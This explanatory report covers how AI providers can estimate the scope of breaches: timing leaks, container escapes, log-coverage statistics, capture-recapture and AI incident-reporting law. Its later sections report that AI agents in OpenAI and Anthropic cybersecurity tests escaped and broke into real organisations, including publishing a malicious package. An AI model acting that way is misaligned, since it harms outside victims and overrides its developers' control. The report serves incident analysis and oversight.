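Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak between customers but loses some of the savings from sharing. Addagada proposes separating only the part of the prompt where customers' texts begin to differ, and estimates that this would keep 93% of the benefit. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) instead shares only text that an automated filter classifies as harmless. *Mirage* (2026) objects that a passage marked as sensitive must still be processed in full for everyone who uses it. A filter also complicates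 an investigation, because the provider can't tell whether a prompt was exposed without knowing how the filter classified it.

### Containers on shared machines

In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use Nvidia's graphics processors. A malicious container could take full control of the machine it ran on. *A critical flaw in Nvidia’s toolkit allows AI container escapes* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7 and could expose the data and models of several customers on the same machine. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8. Wiz's researchers had demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

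The risk is greatest on platforms where customers supply their own containers. On a service that accepts only prompts, an attacker would first have to find a way to run code.

To scope a container escape, the investigator starts with the history of which containers ran on the machine, which has to come from a central system, not the machine's own logs. Suppose a malicious container ran for six hours alongside those of 12 customers, and the provider rebuilt the machine two weeks later. If nine other customers used it in between, 21 are in scope, plus any earlier customers whose files were still on the disk. The investigator also has to trace any credentials on the machine.

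A list of neighbouring containers can miss data that an attacker could reach. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw that Unit 42 found in the programming toolkit for Vertex AI. In Unit 42's test, code inside a serving container obtained an access token that opened other model files in the same Google-managed project. The code did not need to escape from the container, so an investigator should check what each container's identity could open as well as which containers ran beside it.

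### Flaws with no recorded use

When researchers report a flaw before anyone is known to have used it, the provider has very little evidence to narrow the scope below everyone who used a vulnerable machine. Suppose a provider ran shared machines with the Nvidia flaw for two years, and 3,000 customers used them. If the provider finds no sign of an escape, the number of affected customers could still be anywhere from zero to 3,000. "No evidence of misuse" would be accurate even if an attacker had used the flaw 18 months earlier and the logs from that time no longer existed.

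Leaks from an accidental fault are easier to estimate than leaks from an attack. The ChatGPT fault occurred whenever certain cancelled requests left data behind, whether or not anyone knew about it, so engineers could reproduce it and count the conditions that caused it. Attackers exploit a security flaw only if they have discovered it and want to attack that provider, and counting vulnerable machines doesn't show how likely that is.

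The provider can still reduce the upper limit. Customers who always had dedicated machines may be out of scope. If the provider kept the containers that customers submitted, it can search them for the unusual settings that the flaw requires, even without logs of what the containers did. There may also be far fewer possible attackers than possible victims. If only 80 of the 3,000 customers ever ran their own containers, the provider can investigate those 80 accounts first, including any that someone else might have taken over.

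Evidence of a leak sometimes comes from outside the provider. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and links between July and November 2026. Someone tried to use bait sent to at least three of the providers. In the largest case, thieves took a couple of hundred fake Amazon keys and tested some within hours. Dragos concluded that the thieves had almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts processed alongside the bait.

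Each piece of bait was unique, so Dragos could tell which prompt it came from. If the sender also records when each prompt went out, the earliest and latest stolen pieces show the minimum length of the theft, even if the provider has no logs. The bait can't show how many other customers shared the servers, and pieces that nobody tried to use may also have been stolen.

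## Estimating the scope in the first days

In the first days after a break-in, a provider usually has only a lower and an upper bound on the number of customers whose data the intruder opened. At the invented provider, whose logs cover only the last six days (5 to 10 March) of the ten-day intrusion, the bounds were 40 and 400. The other 360 customers want to know how likely it is that the intruder opened their secrets during the four days without logs. They can't wait for the investigation to end, because thieves may test a stolen AI key within half an hour. Simple statistics can narrow the range, but each method depends on assumptions that may be false.

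### Scaling up from partial logs

The quickest estimate divides the number of recorded cases by the log coverage, the share of relevant activity that surviving records would show. If L is the number of customers with recorded reads and c is the coverage, then

estimated total = L / c = 40 / 0.6 ≈ 67.

On this estimate, the intruder also opened the secrets of about 27 of the other 360 customers, or 7%. Chance alone makes the figure uncertain. If each customer whose secrets the intruder opened had a 60% chance of appearing in the logs, finding 40 of them there would be unsurprising for any true total between about 55 and 80.

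The calculation assumes that the intruder was equally active on logged and unlogged days, which is often untrue. Hugging Face's daily totals from July 2026 show how large the error can be. Without the logs for 10 and 13 July, the calculation would have given about 25,600 actions instead of about 17,600, or 45% too many. Without the logs for 11 and 12 July, it would have given about 10,100, or 43% too few.

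The formula also assumes that the intruder opened each customer's secrets once. If the intruder opened them twice, at unrelated times, the chance that at least one read fell on a logged day is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the 40 recorded customers imply a total of only 48. If the intruder made a bulk copy, the estimate is too low. For example, an intruder who copied the whole store in ten minutes on 2 March would have taken the secrets of all 400 customers, and the 40 in the logs may be those the intruder returned to later.

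Coverage also depends on the route the intruder took. In autumn 2023, an intruder got into the customer-support system of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. SecurityWeek quotes Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, as saying that investigators missed the suspicious downloads for 14 days. Opening a file from a support case created one kind of log entry, while opening it from the system's Files tab, as the intruder did, created another. Suppose the invented provider's logs record three of the four ways to open a secret, and the intruder used all four equally. Coverage is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, and the estimate rises from 67 to 89.

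The estimate improves if the provider counts the 60 customers with complete logs separately. Ten of them have recorded reads, so only the other 30 customers with recorded reads need scaling up, which gives an estimate of 10 + 30/0.6 = 60.

### What "no evidence of access" is worth

A customer with no recorded read needs the probability that the intruder opened its secrets anyway. Let p be the probability of access before anyone checks the logs. There are two ways to end up with no record. Either the intruder did not open the secrets, which has probability 1 − p, or the intruder opened them and the logs missed it, which has probability p(1 − c). These add up to 1 − pc, so the probability of access when there is no record is

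p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

The invented provider's first estimate was 67 out of 400, so p is about one in six. With 60% coverage, the formula gives 7.4%, or about 27 out of 360.

| Log coverage | Chance of access if p was 1 in 6 | Chance of access if p was 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 30% | 12.3% | 41% |
| 60% | 7.4% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

If the logs would record an access with probability c, finding no record multiplies the odds that access occurred by 1 − c. At 99% coverage, the odds fall to a hundredth of what they were. With no logs, the odds stay the same, so "no evidence of access" gives the customer no information about whether access occurred.

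The provider still has to choose p. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet occurred in the available data, recommends using whatever is known beforehand, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. The invented provider knows that the intruder opened the secrets of ten of the 60 customers with complete logs, which is also one in six. If the intruder was looking for AI keys, p should be higher for customers that had stored one.

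The paper also warns that deliberately cautious figures can worsen later decisions that rely on them. A provider that told all 360 customers to assume a 50% chance of access would not help them decide which keys to replace first.

Finding no recorded reads for any customer is strong evidence against an intruder who worked through customers one at a time. If the intruder opened the secrets of five customers at unrelated times, logs with 60% coverage would miss all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if the intruder opened all five in a single session, the logs would miss them 40% of the time, and the chance would be the same if the session covered all 400 customers.

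### Examining a sample of the remaining customers

The provider could examine some of the 360 customers more closely, for example by helping them search their own records for use of their keys from the intruder's addresses. Suppose it checks 60 chosen at random and finds no sign of theft. If the intruder had opened the secrets of a proportion q of the 360, the chance of this result would be about (1 − q)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/60, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so the 95% upper bound on q is about 5%, or 18 customers.

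This shortcut is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For more than 30 patients, the upper limit on the risk is 3 divided by the number of patients. The rule slightly overstates the limit here because 60 customers are a large share of 360, and an exact calculation gives a limit of 16.

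This result conflicts with the estimate of 27. If the intruder had opened the secrets of 27 of the 360, a random sample of 60 would have included none of them only about 0.6% of the time. Either the extrapolation was too high, perhaps because the intruder was less active in the first four days, or the examination missed some thefts.

An examination like this can easily miss thefts, since it can't detect a stolen key that nobody has used yet. If it detects only half of thefts, the upper bound doubles to 10%, or 36 customers.

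The choice of customers also affects the estimate. Customers that volunteer probably keep better records than the rest, and may be better protected. The provider also has to leave out the 50 customers it has already cleared because they deposited their secrets after the unlogged days. If a sample of 60 included those 50, only the other ten would provide any information about 1 to 4 March, and the upper bound would be 26% of the 310 customers still in doubt, or 80.

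### Comparing two lists of victims

Suppose the provider, instead of examining a sample, asks all its customers to report misuse of their keys. Thirty do, and 20 of them are among the 40 customers in the provider's logs, so the two lists together contain 50 customers.

Biologists use a similar overlap to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch another group. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the share of the second group with tags should match the share of the whole population that they tagged. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, the simplest form of capture-recapture. With the provider's logs as the first catch and the customers' reports as the second,

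20 / 30 = 40 / N, so N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

About ten customers would then be on neither list. The ratio 20/30 also gives an estimate of log coverage that doesn't depend on counting days. It is 67%, close to the 60% the provider calculated from the dates. With only 30 reports, though, the true coverage could plausibly be from 47% to 83%. That would put the total between 48 and 85, and the provider already has 50 names.

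The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every victim has the same chance of appearing on each, but large customers may keep better records and so report misuse more often. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) presents a method that requires the lists to be independent only among cases with the same measured characteristics. The provider could apply this idea by making separate estimates for large and small customers. Even then, 60 may be too low, because a customer whose key the intruder copied in the unlogged days but never used can't appear on either list.

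The provider may make the lists dependent if it warns the 40 customers in its logs before the others. Those 40 will probably look harder for misuse, which will increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

| Customers on both lists | Customers on at least one list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 28 | 42 | 43 |

The provider should therefore record which reports came in before it sent any warnings.

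Two lists drawn from the same stolen archive can't be used this way. CloudSEK's and Hudson Rock's lists of organisations linked to the March tampering with LiteLLM may be an example. Each has about 2,500 names. If 2,400 names appeared on both, the formula would give a total of about 2,600, and the two firms would appear to have found nearly every victim. But victims whose data was not in the archive would be missing from both lists, so the match would show only that the firms had read the archive in much the same way.

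More lists can help reveal dependence between them. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) describes how statisticians fit models to the overlaps among several partial lists of victims to estimate how many people are on none. A provider could add a third list, from the companies that issued the stolen keys. There are eight combinations of being on or off three lists, and the provider can see all but the customers on none. With about 50 names spread over the other seven, some combinations would contain only a few customers, and the estimate would be fragile.

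### Downloads of a tampered release

Makers of tampered software can make a quick estimate from their usual download rate. LiteLLM's altered version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 104 minutes on 21 October 2026. Help Net Security cites Socket's figure of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so if downloads are evenly spread,

23,000,000 × 104 / 10,080 ≈ 237,000

copies of LiteLLM, in all versions, went out during that time.

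The method can be tested on the March incident. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) put LiteLLM's downloads at roughly 3 million a day, or about 96,000 in 46 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* used PyPI's download logs and counted 46,996 downloads of the two altered versions in that time, 49% of the estimate. This fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version.

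Applying the same share to October gives an estimate of 95,000 to 119,000 downloads of the altered version, about twice the 49,000 that Wiz reported. More companies may have pinned their version after March, or those 104 minutes may have been quieter than average. FutureSearch had its count a day after it first reported the March attack, so an estimate from the average rate is mostly useful in the first hours, or for a registry that doesn't publish its logs.

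Of the 46,996 downloads in March, 14,532 were of version 1.82.7, which was harmless unless a program loaded the gateway component. The other 32,464 were of version 1.82.8. FutureSearch treats the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 made with Python's standard installer as environments where the malicious code ran. None of these figures is a count of victims.

One company can have many environments, so a count of affected environments can overstate the number of affected companies. A company that rebuilds its software every five minutes could have downloaded the October version 20 times in 104 minutes, while another could have downloaded it once and copied it to hundreds of machines. The March release may have exposed as few as 125 organisations.

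### How Okta, Vercel and OpenAI revised their accounts

Okta published three accounts of the 2023 break-in within six weeks.

| Date in 2023 | Whom Okta described as affected |
|---|---|
| 20 October | Certain customers with files in recent support cases; no impact on customers it had not contacted |
| 3 November | 134 customers whose files the intruder accessed, less than 1% of the total |
| 29 November | Nearly all customers, through a list of everyone who used the support system |

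Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023) reassured customers whom Okta had not contacted. Two weeks later, Bradbury's *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023) put the number of affected customers at 134 and described the investigation as finalized. The affected group grew about 137-fold, from 134 to all of Okta's business customers, of which Cybersecurity Dive reports there were more than 18,400.

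Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains how the company found the mistake. Its investigators reran the intruder's reports and noticed that the intruder's copy of one was larger than theirs. When they removed the report's filters, the file size came much closer to the one in the logs. The intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of all the system's users. Investigators at an AI provider can make the same comparison for any export in their logs, even if the logs don't show what it contained.

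Okta's two counts of customers affected by its October breach describe different losses, although Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) presented the second as a correction of the first. The first count covered 134 customers. Some of their files contained session tokens, which can let a thief take over a login, and the intruder ultimately compromised five of these customers. For 99.6% of the users on the second, longer list, the only contact details were a name and email address, which are mainly useful for phishing. Customers outside the 134 therefore had to watch for phishing emails, though Okta had earlier told them that their support tickets were not affected. An early estimate is much more useful if it names the kind of data it covers.

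Vercel (2026) first identified a "limited subset" of customers whose environment variables the intruder had compromised in its April 2026 break-in. It then searched its logs for further signs of the intruder and found a small number of additional accounts. The search also found accounts with signs of compromise that did not appear to come from Vercel's systems. Counting those accounts would have overstated the incident, but a provider should still warn their owners, as Vercel did. Vercel published no totals, so outsiders can't tell how much the count grew.

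OpenAI's first statement on the break-in by its test agents, on 21 July 2026, named Hugging Face as the only outside organisation whose systems they had entered. A week later, OpenAI added four accounts on four other services, which raised the number of outside services in the incident from one to five. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) also noted the increase. OpenAI's update included a few more accounts that its models had entered during other tests.

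Public figures also depend on what a company chooses to publish. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* recounts that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it, an omission that better statistics would not have corrected.

### Anthropic's search for rare events

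After OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for runs in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500.

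Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January. The company had used AI agents to search for transcripts, and they overlooked a set that belonged in the review. Anthropic found the set in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The first review covered 141,006 runs, but it could not detect incidents in runs it left out. Investigators of a break-in make the same mistake when they search every log on their list without checking that the list is complete.

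Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. With events this rare, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to sort through about 920 false alarms to find the seven real cases.

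Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak test of the search. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain. Capture-recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between two searches, would give 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, suggesting that none are missing. But both searches relied on AI models, which may miss the same incidents. A provider can better test its own search by planting invented intrusions in copies of its logs. If the search finds all 60 of 60, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence, for intrusions like the planted ones.

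Victims' reports would not have worked as the second list for a capture-recapture estimate. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity, so neither would have been on that list. With no overlap between the two lists, the formula divides by zero.

The total also depends on which organisations Anthropic counted as affected. In one of the three incidents, a model published a malicious package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic counted one affected organisation for that incident, a security company whose systems the model then entered. A company tracing a tampered software release would usually treat all 15 systems as exposed.

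### Whether first estimates run low

The figures from Okta, Vercel, OpenAI and Anthropic all rose. Fireworks AI's account of its October breaches also expanded, and Uber's public total grew as more filings appeared. If first estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, all six would increase only 1.6% of the time.

But these six cases are not a fair sample, because an increase in the estimate is more likely to make news than a decrease. Suppose increases and decreases are equally common, but a decrease is only a tenth as likely to attract attention. Then 91% of the revisions people hear about would be increases, and six revisions chosen at random from those would all be increases 56% of the time.

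A better reason to expect some first figures to be low is that some providers count only customers with recorded reads. That count is a lower bound, and it usually rises as investigators find more records. When a provider starts by counting everyone at risk, the figure tends to fall. Railway, for example, first warned every customer and later put the affected share at no more than 1.85% of workspaces. Outside estimates can also fall, as happened when SOCRadar examined the 2,500 organisations linked to LiteLLM.

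To measure how first estimates tend to change, a researcher would have to list incidents when companies first disclose them and follow every one for a year or more, including those whose figures never change. An unchanged figure would still be hard to interpret, since the first estimate may have been right or the company may have stopped looking. Okta's count grew about 137-fold, while Anthropic's rose by a third. Until someone does this research, there is no sound basis for multiplying a first estimate by a standard correction.

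### A form for an early statement

A provider can avoid much confusion by publishing its lower bound, best estimate and upper bound for the incident's scope together, with the date and the log coverage. For example, a hypothetical provider could issue three versions of this estimate over the first days.

| | 4 April | 8 April | 12 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figures count | Customers whose secrets the intruder opened | Customers whose secrets the intruder opened | Customers whose secrets or datasets the intruder opened |
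| Lower bound | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Best estimate | 67 | 60 | 80 |
| Upper bound | 400 | 350 | 370 |
| Log coverage | 6 of 10 days | 6 of 10 days | First store, 6 of 10 days; second store, complete |

By 8 April the provider has used the deposit dates to rule out 50 customers and has received reports from ten customers that were not in its logs. The best estimate falls even though the number of known victims has grown. Capture-recapture and extrapolation with the deposit dates both give 60, which is somewhat reassuring because the two methods can fail for different reasons. On 12 April the provider adds the 20 customers whose datasets the intruder opened in the second store. That store's logs are complete, so all three figures rise by 20.

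The log coverage entry should also list any routes that the logs don't record, since Okta's investigators had logs for the right dates but looked at the wrong kind of log entry. If the provider doesn't know its log coverage, it should publish only the two bounds, without a best estimate.

The form also lets the provider answer individual customers. On 8 April, 300 customers remain in doubt, and the best estimate implies that the intruder opened the secrets of about ten of them, or 3%. A 3% chance is low enough for a customer to finish urgent work before searching months of its own records, but the customer should still replace its key immediately.

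Providers should keep each version of an estimate online after they publish the next one. Vercel lists its updates by date and time, and LiteLLM kept its early statements on the October release with a note that some were wrong. When a provider changes a figure, it should explain which assumption failed, as Okta did with the report's filters. A customer that skipped a check because of the old figure can then tell whether it needs to do it.

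## What AI laws require providers to report

An AI provider with a first estimate of an incident's scope must also determine which authorities to tell and how soon. Privacy, cybersecurity and securities laws apply to AI companies as they do to others. The EU, California and New York have added AI-specific reporting duties, but these apply to few companies, and the two state laws cover the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury.

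The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The state laws call that company the "developer", which is clearer because many AI providers run models that other companies made.

| Law | Who must report | First report due | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
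| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Depends on national law |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
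| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours after a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The EU duty for the most advanced models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires reports "without undue delay" and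 sets no number of days.

The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer can sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. The incident measure in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the deadline based on what the model's involvement led to.

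| Result | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so an intrusion that goes unnoticed for three months creates no duty to report during that time. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer can't wait for proof.

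The first report includes the start and end dates, or the best approximations, along with the harm, the affected group and the chain of events. The developer can note that some information is still missing. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule suits an investigation whose scope changes as records turn up. But the Code doesn't require upper and lower bounds or log coverage, so the AI Office may not know whether "40 customers" means all the likely victims or only the known ones.

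The Code defines exfiltration of weights as "access or transfer" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A developer whose logs show that an intruder read the weights therefore has something to report even if it can't tell whether the intruder copied them.

The five-day deadline has a legal weakness, however. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), lists death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list theft of weights, and under the Code, the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's own. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that has harmed nobody so far. This argument is stronger for a company that has not signed the Code than for one that has, because the Code explicitly mentions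 theft of weights and is meant to be interpreted in line with its purpose.

The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives developers extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

### The EU duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to report serious incidents. An enterprise customer that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can be the provider of that tool, so this duty may fall on the customer while Article 55 applies to the model's developer. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the provider reports to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products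 on sale. The provider has 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, which contains the reporting duty and took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the most natural reading is that nobody has anything to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027. The Commission's guidance on the duty is still a draft, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

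Even then, the Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The RAISE Act uses the same definition, and so does an Illinois law, SB 315. It has four parts:

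1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

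The first part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, as published by Counsel Stack, covers access to, modification of and exfiltration of model weights only if they result in death or injury. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* gives the same interpretation in its table of reporting windows. Someone could therefore steal the weights of even the most capable model without creating a duty to report under this law, as long as no one is killed or injured as a result.

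According to the text at Counsel Stack, the 24-hour rule applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under a literal reading, a theft that threatens lives but has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, so neither deadline starts.

New York's law has a stricter reporting deadline. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72-hour period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal determination. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

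Suppose that in 2027 a developer covered by all these rules discovers on 4 April that an intruder read its model's weights in March. On 20 May it learns that someone used the stolen model in an attack that injured a person. If it files each report on the last permitted day, the dates are as follows.

| Date | EU Code of Practice | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | First report | Nothing due | Nothing due |
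| 7 May | Update | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 23 May | Nothing due | First report | Nothing due |
| 4 June | Update | Nothing further due | First report |

The AI Office learns of the theft 44 days before New York and 56 days before California. If the developer never finds out about the injury, neither state learns of the theft.

New York's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but not the number of customers affected. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas the Code of Practice requires updates. Members of the public can also file reports, so an enterprise customer that notices a possible incident could report it to the state directly.

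Neither state's reports will help other customers directly. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts California's reports from the state's public records law, and New York does the same for its own. From 2028, New York's office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised totals.

Both laws limit their fines to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers still have the same duty to report incidents. New York's law rules out private lawsuits, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

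### Stolen weights, stolen prompts and a tampered model

| Event | EU Code of Practice | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals the weights of a covered model | Report within five days | Report only if death or bodily injury results |
| An intruder steals customers' prompts | Usually no report, unless the model's own actions led to the theft | Usually no report |
| An intruder alters the stored weights | Report within five days, because the intruder had access to them | Report only if death or bodily injury results |
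| An intruder plants documents in the training data | Report if the altered model leads to a listed harm | Report if the altered model causes a listed harm, or deceives its developer as described in the fourth part |

Under the state laws, the reporting duty depends on whether stolen weights have led to an injury, which the developer may have no way of finding out. The thief runs the model on private machines, and a victim of a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, may never learn which model the attacker used.

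The AI laws don't cover stolen prompts because the harm comes from the provider's storage. When intruders took Notion's transcripts from Fireworks AI, the model that answered the questions played no part in the theft. If an AI agent broke into the storage system, its developer would have five days to report the incident, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. The company that lost the prompts would still have no duty under the Code.

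Tampering is the least settled case. The Code's definition of exfiltration seems to cover an intruder who changes the finished weights, since that requires access to them. Poisoning the training data doesn't require that access, and neither does changing a system prompt, such as the change that made Grok raise a political claim in unrelated conversations. In those cases the developer has to look at what the model did afterwards to decide whether to report the incident.

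### Platforms that run other companies' models

A platform such as Fireworks AI has no duty under Article 55, SB 53 or the RAISE Act when it runs open-weight models that others trained. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. New York's RAISE Act covers whoever trained the model, or started its training, using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, but an ordinary customer's adapter adds far too little computation to reach the threshold.

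The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI therefore appear to have triggered no report under any AI law. The same is true of the stolen keys at Railway and Northflank and the altered release of LiteLLM, since none of these companies was acting as the developer of a covered model. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the EU's systemic-risk rules. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find a better test.

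Reporting is more complicated when a cloud company runs a closed model for its developer. If someone steals the weights of an Anthropic model from Amazon's servers, Anthropic must report the theft, but its five days start only when it learns of it. The Code asks developers to tell downstream companies where they can report incidents, but that doesn't require those companies to report. How quickly the AI Office hears of the theft would depend largely on what Amazon had agreed to tell Anthropic.

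### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU reporting duty faced its first serious test when AI agents broke out of their developers' tests. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether it had been affected and published its first statement on 21 July. Even if the five-day limit ran from 16 July, OpenAI met it if it notified the Commission before publishing. Anthropic had found its three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July, so it met the limit only if it notified the Commission by 29 July. These rough calculations rely on published dates and assume that the Code applied to these incidents, which some lawyers dispute.

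On 2 August, two days after the officials spoke, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate these models and restrict their sale in the EU. Regulation 2026/1744 separately strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems that it supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, and order a company to keep all data needed to judge its compliance. The power to order a company to keep data may be the most valuable to an investigator, but an order that arrives in the sixth week can't recover logs that the company deleted after 30 days.

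In October the Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* adds that the Commission asked whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said the Commission was assessing the replies.

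The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover models in testing. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules won't apply during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

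The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did attack real companies. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended use, and neither company intended its agents to leave the test. The exemption also covers only models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so if OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, it would have a hard time claiming the exemption for both.

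The Commission could also rely on the Code, whose signatories promised to track and report serious incidents along a model's whole lifecycle, explicitly including development before release. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to fine a company for breaking that promise, but it could still treat the breach as evidence of how seriously the company takes its other commitments.

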